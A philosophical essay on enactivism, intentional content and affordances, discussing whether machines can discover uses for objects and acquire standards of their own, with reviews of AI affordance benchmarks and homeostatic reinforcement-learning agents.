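In *Radicalizing Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin (2013) accept that there is a gap between biological function and truth. They argue that the minds of animals and infants, and much of what adults do, involve no content. Their book *Evolving Enactivism* uses the term "Ur-intentionality", from a German prefix meaning original or primitive, for being directed at things without representing them as being any particular way. The frog's biology explains why its snapping is aimed at flies and why it can misfire. On their view, a frog that snaps at empty air because someone has stimulated its optic nerve has failed but has not been wrong about anything.

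On this view, content arises when people acquire practices such as language, in which speakers, in the philosopher Huw Price's phrase, "bind themselves, in principle, to standards beyond themselves". Suppose that everyone in a village says the water by the weir is poisoned, and this keeps children away from a dangerous current. The claim is useful, but a villager who tests the water can object that it is false, and the others can't answer her just by pointing out how many children it has saved. Their practice of making and challenging claims includes a standard of truth, which a useful claim can fail to meet.

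Explaining content by social practice looks circular if nobody can learn such a practice without already having thoughts that are true or false. Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The natural origins of content*, reject the assumption that intentionality always involves content. Taking part in a social practice may require a mind that is directed at things, but if a mind can be directed at things without content, the explanation isn't circular. Rowlands (2015), in *Hard Problems of Intentionality*, objects that the idea of this contentless directedness, or Ur-intentionality, is problematic, and that Hutto and Satne don't show how to get from it to content. To correct a child who calls a cold stove hot, an adult apparently has to recognise that what the child said is false. We need to know how people could have begun to correct one another before anyone could recognise that a statement was false.

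Critics also argue that if function and information can't produce content, social practices can't either, since those practices consist of organisms interacting. Hutto and Myin reply that a problem that can't be solved with some resources may be solvable with others, and that they can draw on anthropology and developmental psychology. This reply is fair but incomplete, since they describe their own account as a sketch.

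Hutto and Myin's view also has an awkward consequence for how we describe animals. When a squirrel digs where it buried a nut that another squirrel has since stolen, we would naturally say that the first squirrel wrongly takes the nut to be there. Hutto and Myin can say that its past dealings with the nut direct it to the place. This explains the digging, but it gives up the ordinary way of distinguishing a mistaken squirrel from a merely unlucky one.

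Carl Sachs, in a comment on Hutto and Myin's post about the book, raises a difficulty for the view that adults respond to things with one capacity and make judgements with another. If they do, perceptual judgement should be like chessboxing, in which competitors alternate between rounds of chess and boxing, but seeing that a slope is steep feels like doing one thing. McDowell avoids this difficulty by holding that language changes human perception itself, though this makes it harder to say what people share with other animals.

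### Caring about getting things right

A practice of correction would be pointless if nobody cared whether what they said was true. John Haugeland argued in an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), that this kind of caring is necessary for the original intentionality distinctive of human beings. He thought that asking how anything can be about anything means asking how there can be a difference between being right and wrong about things that depends on the things themselves.

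Haugeland's main example is science. Scientists have skills for carrying out experiments, and laws that permit only some of the results they might get. When a result conflicts with a law, they have to find out what went wrong. Someone who wrote down both and didn't mind the conflict would not be doing science. Haugeland calls caring about such conflicts "giving a damn". It usually leads scientists to resolve the conflict within their theory. When they repeatedly fail, they need a deeper kind of responsibility, the willingness to give up the whole theory.

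A commitment to getting things right is different from an organism's stake in its own survival, and the two can conflict. In 1984 the doctor Barry Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* to test whether it caused stomach disease. He became ill, which supported his hypothesis but harmed his body. An organism can also have a metabolism without any commitment to getting things right, as the bacteria did.

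In the interview, Haugeland says he is confident that computational machines cannot take responsibility. His reason is that a computer can't refuse to run whatever program has the highest priority, whereas people can decide that they ought not to do what they have been told. This reason doesn't depend on metabolism, so it would count against a living creature that could never refuse but not against a machine that could. A defender of the enactive view could say that only a creature with something at stake in staying alive could come to care about truth, but Haugeland does not argue for this there.

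### Flames, storms and metal beads

If self-maintenance makes things matter to a system, it is hard to see why nothing matters to a candle flame. Bickhard describes how a flame keeps itself hot enough to burn, melts the wax that feeds it, and creates an air current that brings in oxygen and removes waste. A hurricane also sustains itself. Rising moist air releases heat as its vapour condenses, which makes more air rise and draws in moist air from over the sea. *Living systems* points out that we don't say a flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve itself.

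Bickhard accepts that flames are self-maintaining, but observes that a flame can only burn, even when the wax runs low. A bacterium can swim or tumble, and does whichever suits the conditions. Di Paolo's adaptivity excludes flames and hurricanes for much the same reason, since a hurricane heading for cold water does nothing to avoid it.

A laboratory system studied by De Bari and colleagues makes the line harder to draw. It consists of metal beads in a shallow dish of oil under a very high voltage. The beads join into branching trees that repair themselves when damaged, move towards sources of energy and change shape to get round obstacles. They look as though they are trying to survive. But the trees also tend towards arrangements that dissipate electrical energy faster, so they may hold together only because this lets more current flow. Barandiaran and Moreno could exclude the trees because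 they have no separate part that regulates the rest. This would be a principled answer, but whether anything matters to a system would then depend in large part on how its control is organised, when it was supposed to depend on the system being alive.

### Acting against one's own survival

Living things also do much that doesn't keep them alive. Pacific salmon stop feeding when they enter a river, swim upstream to spawn, and die soon afterwards. If things are good for an animal only when they help it maintain itself, then the river is bad for the salmon, and its skill in getting there harms it.

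An enactivist could reply that the salmon maintains its lineage. That explains the salmon, but it makes reproduction, rather than the individual's self-maintenance, the source of the standard.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Di Paolo and colleagues instead think that patterns of perception and action, and patterns of social life, can regulate themselves as metabolism does. Smoking damages a smoker's body, but each cigarette strengthens the craving that leads to the next, so the habit sustains itself. A hunger striker may be upholding a commitment to other people. This view allows for the many things people care about more than their health. But if a self-sustaining habit can set a standard for success and failure, we need a reason to think the habit must belong to something alive.

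An enactivist could instead say that a creature must have a life to lose for anything to matter to it, but that not everything it cares about has to preserve that life. This is the weaker version of the necessary condition, which allows a belief about a distant battle to have content because the believer is a creature that copes. It fits both the salmon and the hunger striker, but an enactivist who adopts it can no longer claim that survival explains what in particular matters to them.

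### Does "flourish" add anything?

The account seems to work better if coping aims at flourishing as well as survival. A hen in a small cage may live longer than one in a farmyard, but she can't scratch the ground or bathe in dust, and most people would say she is doing worse. The gull that plays with a stick is then no longer an awkward case, because play may be part of a good life for a gull.

But we then need to know what makes a life go well. If the standard is what members of the species normally do, it may depend on the species' history after all. If the standard is how life feels to the organism, flourishing requires sentience, and it is doubtful whether bacteria are sentient. Thompson (2025), in *Could all life be sentient*, distinguishes being able to respond to a stimulus from being able to feel, so a bacterium's swimming towards sugar does not by itself show that it feels anything.

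Appealing to flourishing raises a further problem in the human case, because many would include knowledge and understanding in a flourishing human life. If we explain what it is for a thought to be about the world by its contribution to flourishing, and then explain flourishing partly as having true thoughts about the world, the explanation is circular. Appealing to survival instead avoids this circularity, but it leaves out much of what matters to people.

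### Do affordances need an agent's own norms?

Ecological psychologists, who follow Gibson, have the same disagreement with enactivists about past selection and present life. Manuel Heras-Escribano, in *The Philosophy of Affordances* (2019), treats affordances as dispositions that result from the shared evolutionary history of animals and their environments. He restricts norms to human social conventions, so on his view an animal can perceive affordances without having norms of its own.

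Sepúlveda-Pedro (2021), in *In the Pursuit of an Ecological and Enactive Theory of Affordances*, objects that this leaves out the individual. An apple is edible for us because our bodies need its nutrients now, not just because natural selection favoured ancestors who could digest it. Organisms also develop and improvise in ways that evolution did not determine in advance. Sepúlveda-Pedro adds that a robot could exploit possibilities for action efficiently, and so satisfy the ecological definition, without perceiving anything. He thinks perceiving requires a living body whose condition can feel better or worse to it.

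He is right that history doesn't determine what is edible for a particular person. Someone with hereditary fructose intolerance has the same apple-eating ancestors as everyone else, and an apple can make them seriously ill. But Heras-Escribano could accept this without mentioning norms, by relating the disposition to the person's present body. We need norms to say that the illness is *bad* for the person, which is the part of Gibson's definition about good and ill.

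Feelings are a worse guide to what an apple affords. An apple is still edible to someone who has just had a large meal and finds the thought of eating unpleasant. In Withagen's terms, the person's condition affects whether the apple invites eating, not whether it affords eating.

Ecological psychologists also claim to have more evidence for their view. *The Emergence of Ur-Intentionality* notes that they have tested their ideas about perceptual learning on human beings for decades, and that enactivists have done nothing on the same scale. But experiments on affordances don't usually test where norms come from. For example, people's judgements about which stairs they can climb depend on their leg length, which both sides can explain.

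## Can machines find and use affordances?

Even Sepúlveda-Pedro allows that a robot could use the possibilities around it efficiently. Roli and colleagues allow less, arguing that an algorithm cannot find a new use for anything, even if it controls a robot, and that machines based on algorithms therefore can't have general intelligence.

### The engine block and the coconut

People often improvise new uses for objects. To stop a leak in the ceiling, someone might wrap a cork in a waxed rag, push it into the hole and tape it in place. A screwdriver can open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Roli and colleagues point out that an engine block, normally part of a car, could also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a holder for wine bottles or something to crack coconuts on.

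They think nobody could complete such a list, because what an object is good for depends on the goals and abilities of whoever uses it, and these keep changing. They add that we can't deduce one use from another. A paperweight only has to be heavy, so we can know that the block makes a good paperweight without knowing that its corners will break a coconut. In their view, an algorithm works by deduction within the set of categories it starts with, which they call its ontology. It can combine these categories in new ways but can't add to them. They conclude that it can't find a use that wasn't implicit in what its designers gave it.

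A planning program, for example, could work out that the engine block will open a coconut if it already has the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners and that coconuts are breakable, and a rule that breakable things break when they hit such corners. Roli and colleagues don't count this as discovering a use. They compare the program's possibilities to the huge number of ways LEGO bricks fit together, which the manufacturer has settled in advance. Someone with sticky tape and a knife can join the bricks in other ways or cut them into any shape.

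Although nobody can list all of an object's uses, an algorithm might still be able to find them. Nobody can list all the sentences of English either, but a short program with a vocabulary and some grammar rules can produce sentences that nobody has written before. It also doesn't matter much that we can't deduce one use from another. We can't deduce that the block will crack a coconut from its use as a paperweight, but both uses follow from its weight, hardness and shape, and a planner with general facts about these properties could derive uses that its programmers never thought of. So the argument that algorithms can't find such uses depends on the claim that their categories are fixed and that improvising requires new ones.

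Roli and colleagues apply the same argument to robots, although robots encounter things their designers didn't foresee. Suppose a robot has to open a coconut and its only tool is an engine block. Moving about at random, it might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, or it might push the block to the left. The coconut stays shut in both cases, so they argue that the robot can't tell that the first result was useful and the second wasn't. If opening the coconut takes several steps like this, they say, the robot will succeed only by luck, unless its designers have programmed the solution into it.

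This is a difficulty for a robot that learns only from whether the coconut opens. But a robot that can predict the results of its movements doesn't have to move at random. It could compare the predicted result of striking the coconut against the corner with that of pushing the block aside.

They also apply the argument to mathematics, where one might expect algorithms to do well. One of them found a riddle in a mathematics department's coffee room. Algebra gives no simple solution, but someone who looks at the shapes of the digits may notice that the answer is the number of closed loops in them, so 8096 would score five. They also cite Andrew Wiles, who compared his work on Fermat's last theorem to stumbling around a series of dark rooms until he found each light switch. They say that finding the switch takes insight, which is not algorithmic.

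### Jaeger's later versions

Jaeger (2023) extended the argument to language models in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) restated it in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, using the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world every problem is well defined, as in chess, where the rules settle which moves are legal in any position. Animals live in a large world, where cues are scarce and ambiguous, and they have to work out what the problem is before they can solve it. Jaeger and colleagues call this "relevance realization" and hold that even bacteria do it and that algorithms can only mimic it.

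In a July 2026 interview for Brain Inspired, *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, Jaeger said that current AI shows "plenty of intelligent behavior" if intelligence is just problem solving. He said that machines lack judgement because nothing is good or bad for them. He explained that this was an argument about how the machines are designed, not an empirical one. But he also made some claims that evidence can test, including that AI models had lately been reaching a plateau.

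### How engineers define affordances

*Reproducible Multimodal Affordance Prediction* (2026) defines affordances as the actions an agent can perform on objects, which the agent works out from images, sounds, touch and other data. This definition leaves out Gibson's "for good or ill", so a frozen pond can afford walking even for a robot with no needs.

Engineers have found, as Gibson did, that affordances depend on the body. In *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a person marked the parts of objects that a hand could wrap around. A narrow two-fingered gripper could not open wide enough to hold some of these parts, but a wider one could, so a robot can't simply copy what people say an object affords.

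Khimya Khetarpal and colleagues gave a more exact definition in *What can I do here?* (2020). They were working on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical reward which actions to take. Suppose the system is in state s and could take action a. Let P(s, a) be the probabilities of the states that might follow, and let I(s, a) be the outcome someone intends the action to have. The pair (s, a) is an affordance if the distance between I(s, a) and P(s, a) is no more than some limit ε.

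For a robot on a frozen pond, the action might be to step forward and the intended outcome to end up standing one pace further on. On firm ice, the robot succeeds 98 times in 100 and falls the other two. The distance between the intended and actual outcomes is half the sum of the differences in probability, or (0.02 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.02. Near a crack, the robot succeeds only 70 times in 100, so the distance is 0.3. If the largest distance allowed, ε, is 0.05, the firm ice affords stepping forward and the ice near the crack doesn't.

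Planning is easier if the robot considers only its affordances. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 five-step plans, but if only three of the ten are affordances each time, there are 243. However, the robot may ignore an action worth trying, such as stepping near the crack when there is no other way off the pond. The definition also takes the intended outcomes as given, as Roli and colleagues would expect of an algorithm.

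SayCan, a system that Google researchers introduced in 2022, combined affordances with a language model. The robot had a fixed set of skills, each with a short description. When someone told it about a spilled drink, the language model scored how useful each skill would be as the next step, and a separate network, which had learned from attempts at the skills, estimated the chance that each would succeed from where the robot was. The robot multiplied the two numbers and chose the skill with the highest product. With made-up numbers, the choice might look like this:

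| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success here | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 |

The robot looks for a sponge first because there isn't one within reach. Once it is next to a sponge, its chance of picking one up might rise to 0.9, and it would then select that skill. SayCan fits Roli and colleagues' description of an algorithm quite well, since it could only ever do things on its list of skills.

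Newer robots often have no such list. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes vision-language-action models, which engineers make by further training a network that has already learned from images and text, so that it produces movements. In one widely used family, a second, smaller network generates the movements in short continuous stretches. The entrants in a 2026 competition trained a model of this type on 100 simulated household tasks. For 14 of the tasks they used an agent based on GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, because it could solve some tasks that their own model couldn't.

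*AffordanceVLA* (2026) presents a robot model that marks where in a picture to act. When the researchers changed the instruction but kept the picture the same, the marked area moved. They call the result an affordance map, but a drawer affords opening even if someone has told the robot to wipe the table. The map is closer to Withagen's invitations, except that what stands out depends on the instruction rather than on any need of the robot's.

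### Tests against people

In *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 17 vision-language models 2,000 questions about the affordances of pictured objects. The best model got 18 per cent right, while people got between 81 and 85 per cent. The models did especially badly on affordances that vary between individuals, such as sitting in a pushchair, which an infant can do but an adult can't, and none got more than about 12 per cent of these right.

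These scores exaggerate the difference. The researchers revised their questions until a model answered them incorrectly, which selected for questions that were hard for models. An answer also counted only if it included every correct option and no others, so choosing three of four correct options earned no credit. Nobody was told how many options were correct.

More recent models do better but are still well behind people. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about pictures and videos, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. GPT-6 Astra came first with 53.6 per cent, against 93.1 per cent for people. Without the pictures it scored 6.6 per cent, so most of its correct answers depended on seeing them. The human score may be slightly too high, because reviewers discarded questions on which people disagreed. Scores for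 versions 4.8, 5 and 5.5 of Anthropic's Claude Opus rose from 23.5 to 30.5 to 44.6 per cent, which doesn't look like the plateau that Jaeger described.

Of the models' errors on affordance questions, 62 per cent were about size and fit. Warren and Whang's walkers were good at judging fit when they decided whether they could get through a gap. But people can also judge whether a van will fit between two cars, which doesn't depend on the width of their own shoulders, so the models' lack of shoulders may not explain their errors. Experience of moving around may still help, though the test doesn't show whether it does.

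Sattigeri (2026), in *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge*, looked for the step where models go wrong. Eight models saw pictures of 19 objects and had to say whether a robot should push, pull or do something else. They were right 16 to 47 per cent of the time, worse than always answering "pull". For a camera, the expected answer was to push the button, but the models explained how to pick the camera up. When Sattigeri named the part, their scores rose to between 68 and 95 per cent.

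These percentages are rough because there were only 19 objects, but every model improved by a large amount. Jaeger might say that the models knew what to do with a button but couldn't tell that it was relevant. But nobody had told them what the robot was trying to achieve, and a person would also need to know that before deciding which part mattered. If the robot was tidying a desk, picking up the camera was the right answer.

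Naming the part also means the model doesn't have to pick it out by itself. Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of many tests in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*. Such tests can show that a system recognises affordances when someone else has already separated the objects from their background, but an animal has to separate objects and recognise their affordances at the same time. A high score on one skill therefore doesn't show that a robot could cope in an unfamiliar kitchen.

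Measurement errors can also mislead. *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models* (2026) follows an earlier study in which the same researchers asked models to describe the same pictures from seven points of view. The answers overlapped little, so the researchers concluded that the uses models report depend heavily on context. They later found that they had counted empty answers, which overlap with nothing, as evidence of different perspectives.

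### Unusual uses

None of these tests requires the kind of improvisation that Roli and colleagues had in mind. *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) came closer with 20 new problems in which the usual tool was missing. For example, someone who needs to drive in a nail without a hammer might have a screwdriver and a saucepan. The saucepan would work because it is heavy, hard and flat, although the screwdriver is the one associated with hammers. One hundred people got about 86 per cent right. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 85 per cent when the researchers asked it to assess each object before choosing. When they asked it only for an answer, it scored about 12 points lower than people.

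The researchers wrote the problems from scratch so that models couldn't have memorised the answers. But each problem offered only four objects, and choosing among them is much easier than noticing an engine block among everything in a garage. In a second experiment with five more objects to choose from, both people and models did worse.

Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) set an even harder choice in *CreativityBench*. They used GPT-5.2 to describe nearly 4,000 household objects, their parts and about 157,000 possible uses, and then to write 14,000 problems. In one, someone has to open a sealed box and can use the tip of a key. Ten models read descriptions of all the objects in the scene and chose one object and one part of it. On average, they chose the right object 51 per cent of the time, but both the right object and the right part only 19 per cent.

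The answers also came from GPT-5.2, and only one counted as correct for each problem. A program checked that no other available part would do the job better, but a sensible person might still disagree with it. Without a score for people, it is hard to say how bad 19 per cent is. But GPT-5.2's own score of only 18 per cent is striking. The model could generate uses for a key when describing keys, but usually couldn't pick out the intended use when it had a problem to solve.

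The group then added pictures in *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), where a model is given a picture of a scene and can retrieve closer views of objects and their parts before it answers. The best model scored 24 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 19 per cent. GPT-5.4 examined fewer than two objects closely on average, but another model examined about five and did no better.

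Training on examples of careful searches and of plausible-sounding mistakes raised a small model's score from 15.6 to 41.7 per cent. The training problems shared no scenes, objects or parts with the test, so the model must have learned something about how to search for a suitable part, rather than which part of each object to choose.

A robot has used a method that answers Roli and colleagues' question about the coconut. In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), the robot begins with a tool that works, and a program changes the tool's features in a simulation to test whether the task still succeeds. For instance, if a hammer works with a shorter handle but not with a soft head, hardness matters and length doesn't. The robot can then look for a real object with the features that matter. This gives it a way to tell useful properties from useless ones before it has solved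 the problem. The researchers still call creative tool use an open problem.

### What the mathematics shows

The results in mathematics are much stronger. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows only very slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month.

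The Jacobian conjecture says, roughly, that if a function moves the points of a space by polynomial formulas and changes volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, other polynomial formulas can reverse it. By July 2026, a counterexample discovered with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to check, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

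Roli and colleagues said that the robot could open its coconut only by blind luck or because its designers had supplied the solution, and they compared its task to mathematical discovery. The counterexample fits neither description, because Tao's remark makes luck unlikely and nobody could have supplied a solution that nobody knew. If finding the solution took insight, then a system running on an ordinary computer can contribute insight. Otherwise, mathematicians can make important discoveries without the kind of insight that Roli and colleagues thought necessary.

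They might answer that the model only worked out what was already implicit in the axioms. They say something similar about chess programs, whose moves follow from the rules even when they surprise us. But the theorems that people prove are also implicit in the axioms, so if Wiles discovered something new, the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture did too.

Jaeger's better reply is that mathematics is a small world. Someone had already stated both conjectures precisely, and there are clear standards for what counts as a proof. A robot in a kitchen has neither advantage, and the tests of affordances show that models are still much worse than people at judging what will fit where. So the mathematics doesn't show that machines can improvise with physical objects. But Roli and colleagues themselves chose mathematics as an example of what algorithms can't do, and they were wrong about that.

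### Are learned categories predefined?

A network that learns from examples doesn't start with a category for things that can cut tape. Roli and colleagues reply that its categories are still implicit in its design and training, and that its designers decide what counts as an improvement. Jaeger wrote in 2023 that the correlations a model learns are "fully precoded in the data".

This is true in one sense, because what a network learns depends on its structure, data and training. But what a person learns depends in the same way on genes, body and experience, and nobody concludes that people never form new concepts. Even on Gibson's theory, a fox that learns to tell strong ice from weak has discovered something, although the two always reflected light differently.

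"Predefined" could also mean that someone wrote the categories down in advance. That was true of the planning program and SayCan's list of skills, but not of learned categories. The small model that improved on new objects had no list of their uses.

A third possibility is that a system can't respond to properties its sensors don't register. Neither a person nor a robot with only a camera can tell that a metal bar is magnetic just by looking at it, but both could find out by holding the bar near some nails. The training experiment doesn't test this kind of discovery, because its new objects still differed in familiar ways, such as shape and hardness. People may still be much better than machines at noticing a kind of property they have never considered before.

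Roli and colleagues also say that an algorithm's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, whereas an organism's actions depend on its history as well. But two networks with the same design can answer the same question differently if they were trained differently, so their histories matter too. Many models stop changing once training ends, while an animal goes on learning, but this isn't a limit on what algorithms can do, because engineers can continue training a model.

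If "implicit" covers whatever a system turns out to be able to learn, no success could show that an algorithm had gone beyond what was implicit in it. But the claim would then no longer give us any reason to expect the robot to fail with the coconut.

### Finding a use and having a use for it

Roli and colleagues also argue that algorithms can't want anything. An affordance helps or hinders an agent in reaching its goals, and on their view only organisms have goals, because only organisms maintain themselves. So an algorithm has no affordances, however well it performs, and a robot that opened every coconut it was given would be serving someone else's goals.

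No test score could refute this, because it isn't a claim about what the robot can do. Roli and colleagues acknowledge that experiments may not distinguish a real agent from a good enough imitation, and they defend their view by arguing that it explains more about living things. Whether a machine could ever have goals of its own is a separate question.

But they also connect the two arguments by saying that a system with no goals of its own can't identify affordances unless someone has defined them in advance. This is a claim about ability, and the evidence counts against it. GPT-4o chose substitute tools about as well as people did, even though someone else had set the problems and the outcome presumably meant nothing to it. To search for a way to open a coconut, a system needs a standard for telling whether the coconut is open, but it can get that standard from someone else.

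## Would a machine with something to lose have content of its own?

If enactivists are right, nothing will matter to a machine until it has to work to stay in existence. Some researchers have tried to build machines with needs, and a few recent artificial agents can go hungry, wear out and die, at least in simulation.

### Building in a need

In the late 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, four linked electrical units, each with a needle that moved in response to the others. When a needle swung too far from the centre, its unit kept switching to new settings at random until the needles settled. Ashby meant this as a model of how animals keep things like body temperature within safe limits. Around 2000 Ezequiel Di Paolo applied the idea to simulated robots that moved towards light. The robots' artificial neurons changed their connections whenever they became too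 active or not active enough. When Di Paolo swapped the robots' left and right sensors, the robots turned away from the light, but some eventually began moving towards it again.

However, a homeostat was in no danger when its needle was in the wrong place. In 2019 Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed making robots from soft, easily damaged materials full of sensors, so that each robot would have a body to protect and could detect what was happening to it.

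Most recent work adapts reinforcement learning, in which an engineer usually decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that the reward should depend on the agent's internal state. Each internal variable has an ideal value, called its set point, and the agent's "drive" measures how far its variables are from their set points. The reward for an action is how much it reduces the drive. Suppose the set point for energy is 100 and an agent has 60. A meal that adds 20 reduces the distance from 40 to 20, so the reward is 20. If the agent already has 100, the same meal takes it 20 past the set point, so the reward is −20.

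In this simple version, a meal is worth the same at 60 as at 80. Keramati and Gutkin let the drive grow faster than the distance, which makes food worth more to a hungrier animal. If the drive is the square of the distance, for example, the meal is worth 1,200 at 60 and 400 at 80.

They also proved that maximising this reward is equivalent to staying close to the set point, provided later rewards count for less. Without this discounting, an agent that went straight from 60 to 100 would earn 40. An agent that first starved down to 10 would lose 50 then gain 90, for the same total of 40. With discounting, the second agent earns less than the first.

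Keramati and Gutkin use the theory to explain an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive signal. The temperature drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated homeostatic agent learned to do the same. The animals' bodies had prepared for cooling that didn't happen, so we might say that something in them had wrongly predicted it.

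### Whose standards are they?

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) distinguish whether such an agent can evaluate its own success from whether the standards of success are its own. They think reinforcement learning settles only the first question, which is notable because Sutton is one of the field's founders.

A system that learns from examples labelled by people can't check its answer until someone supplies the label. A planning program can check whether it has reached its goal, and a thermostat can measure how far the room is from the target temperature at each moment. A reinforcement learner can also evaluate a whole course of action by its results, such as a detour that later proved useful. But people supply the standard in every case. Rafiee and Sutton say that rewarding an agent for things such as learning new skills makes its standards less rigid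 but not fully its own.

Homeostatic agents seem to be better candidates for having content of their own, because their rewards depend on their own condition. But the designer still chooses the set point. If she had set the target energy level to 0 instead of 100, the same agent would earn a reward of 20 for letting its energy fall from 60 to 40.

The obvious reply is that animals didn't choose their set points either. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, imagined someone who wants to hibernate until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect their capsule while they sleep. The robot has to find energy and avoid danger for centuries, but its purposes come from the sleeper. Dennett thought people are survival machines for their genes in much the same way. In *Postscript, 1994* (Dennett, 1994), he recalled his surprise that philosophers dismissed this suggestion,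 since the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

The two cases differ because genes don't want anything. The sleeper could have wanted the robot to do something else, whereas nobody's wishes decide what counts as success for a frog. But this doesn't show that a machine must keep depending on its maker's wishes once it exists.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, call an agent's standards "borrowed" when an engineer sets its reward. They think tracing an animal's set points back to evolution is not enough, because evolution needs organisms that already maintain and reproduce themselves. Their explanation ends with a hypothetical chemical system in which making catalysts and building a container sustain each other, much as a cell's reactions and its membrane do. Such a system can succeed or fail at persisting through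 its own activity.

This may explain how success and failure could exist before any designers did. It doesn't show that a machine could never have standards of its own, and Hamidi and Deacon think the same principle might work in other materials.

A better way to distinguish animals from simulated agents is to ask what would happen if we changed what they pursue. If a surgeon altered a frog's brain so that it avoided flies, the frog would still need food and would starve. A simulated agent needs energy only because its designer wrote a rule that ends its life when it runs out, and she could delete that rule. A physical robot is more like the frog. Its designer can set the target for its battery at 0, but she can't make its motors run on an empty battery. So the robot needs power whatever it is programmed to pursue, though it doesn't follow that any of its states represents this need.

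### An agent that talks to stay alive

In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) built a simulated homeostatic agent whose survival depends partly on what it says. They turned an enactive account of language by Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann into three conditions that engineers can check. The first, embodiment, requires a continuing body, real or simulated, whose state limits what the agent can do and carries the effects of its past actions. Linguistic participation requires that the agent and a partner respond to each other's expressions in ways that change how they act later. Precariousness requires that the agent's ability to continue can decline or fail, partly because of its own actions, and that this influences its behaviour. A chat model without memory meets none of these conditions, and SayCan meets only embodiment.

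The agent starts with 350 units of health, which can fall but never rise. In each encounter a simulated partner makes a request, either politely or in a businesslike way. The agent can answer and appeal for protection, answer and offer an exchange, refuse but appeal anyway, or refuse in silence. At full health, it loses about 1.75 units if it answers, 0.25 if it appeals without answering, and none if it stays silent. It then loses another 4 units to wear and tear unless the partner protects it. These losses grow as health declines, up to about double, and the agent dies when its health reaches zero.

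At full health, the agent takes 4 units of damage if it stays silent. If it answers, it takes 1.75 units when the partner protects it and 5.75 when the partner does not. Answering therefore does less damage on average than silence if the chance of protection is above about 44 per cent.

The agent has to learn how likely each reply is to bring protection. In one population, partners tend to protect an agent that appeals after a polite request or offers an exchange after a businesslike one. In another, these pairings are reversed. The agent estimates the chances from a record of its encounters, taking into account the wording of the request and the partner's past behaviour. It then estimates how much life it would have left after each reply, and chooses accordingly. Its reward is the change in its expected remaining life, and because its health never rises, it can only limit the loss.

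After up to 60 encounters, agents in the two populations had learned opposite habits, which they also showed when unfamiliar partners made new requests. When Chen and Chen shuffled the records so that wordings no longer matched their outcomes, the habits almost disappeared. In one set of 200 lives, agents gave the more effective kind of answer 69 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent when they ignored the wording and the partner's identity. Using what they had learned lengthened the rest of their lives by 1.4 rounds, or 5.3 per cent, and by about 1.6 rounds, or 5.8 per cent, in a second set of 200.

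The agents could also learn about individuals. When a partner behaved in the opposite way to the rest of its population, agents that kept track of this partner lived more than three rounds longer than agents that didn't. The agents' own health influenced their choices less. Giving an agent one expected round of life instead of fifty changed only about 5 in 100 of its choices.

### Resetting the body

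Chen and Chen then copied each of the 400 experienced agents into three conditions. In the first, damage accumulated and death was final. In the second, the agent suffered damage in every round but got its original health back before the next. In the third, its health never changed, and protection earned it points instead.

Giving the more effective answer raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points in all three futures. In the first two, it left the agent with about 0.3 more rounds of expected life at the end of the encounter, but this gain lasted into the next round only in the first. Over 40 rounds, mortal agents that used what they had learned about wording and partners survived 1.3 rounds longer in one set and 1.0 in the other. Agents whose health was reset gained no lasting health from using this knowledge, but they earned 5.8 and 4.6 more points.

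The health gain unsurprisingly disappeared after the experimenters restored the agents' health. The more informative result is that the learning and the influence on partners remained. Suppose an agent estimates a 90 per cent chance that a certain partner will protect it, when the true chance is 10 per cent. The estimate is wrong in all three futures. Mortality affects the consequences for the agent but does not determine whether the estimate is wrong.

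All 400 agents had been mortal while they were learning, so one objection is that their estimates might get their content from that period. But the rule that updates the estimates counts how often partners provided protection and doesn't use the agent's health, so an agent that had never been mortal would learn the same things from the same encounters.

Chen and Chen conclude that their agent has linguistic agency as they define it, but they acknowledge limits. The agent's partners follow scripts, it chooses from four fixed replies, and its designers gave it an exact model of how its body works. They add that it doesn't produce and maintain itself as an organism does.

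### What do simulated agents protect?

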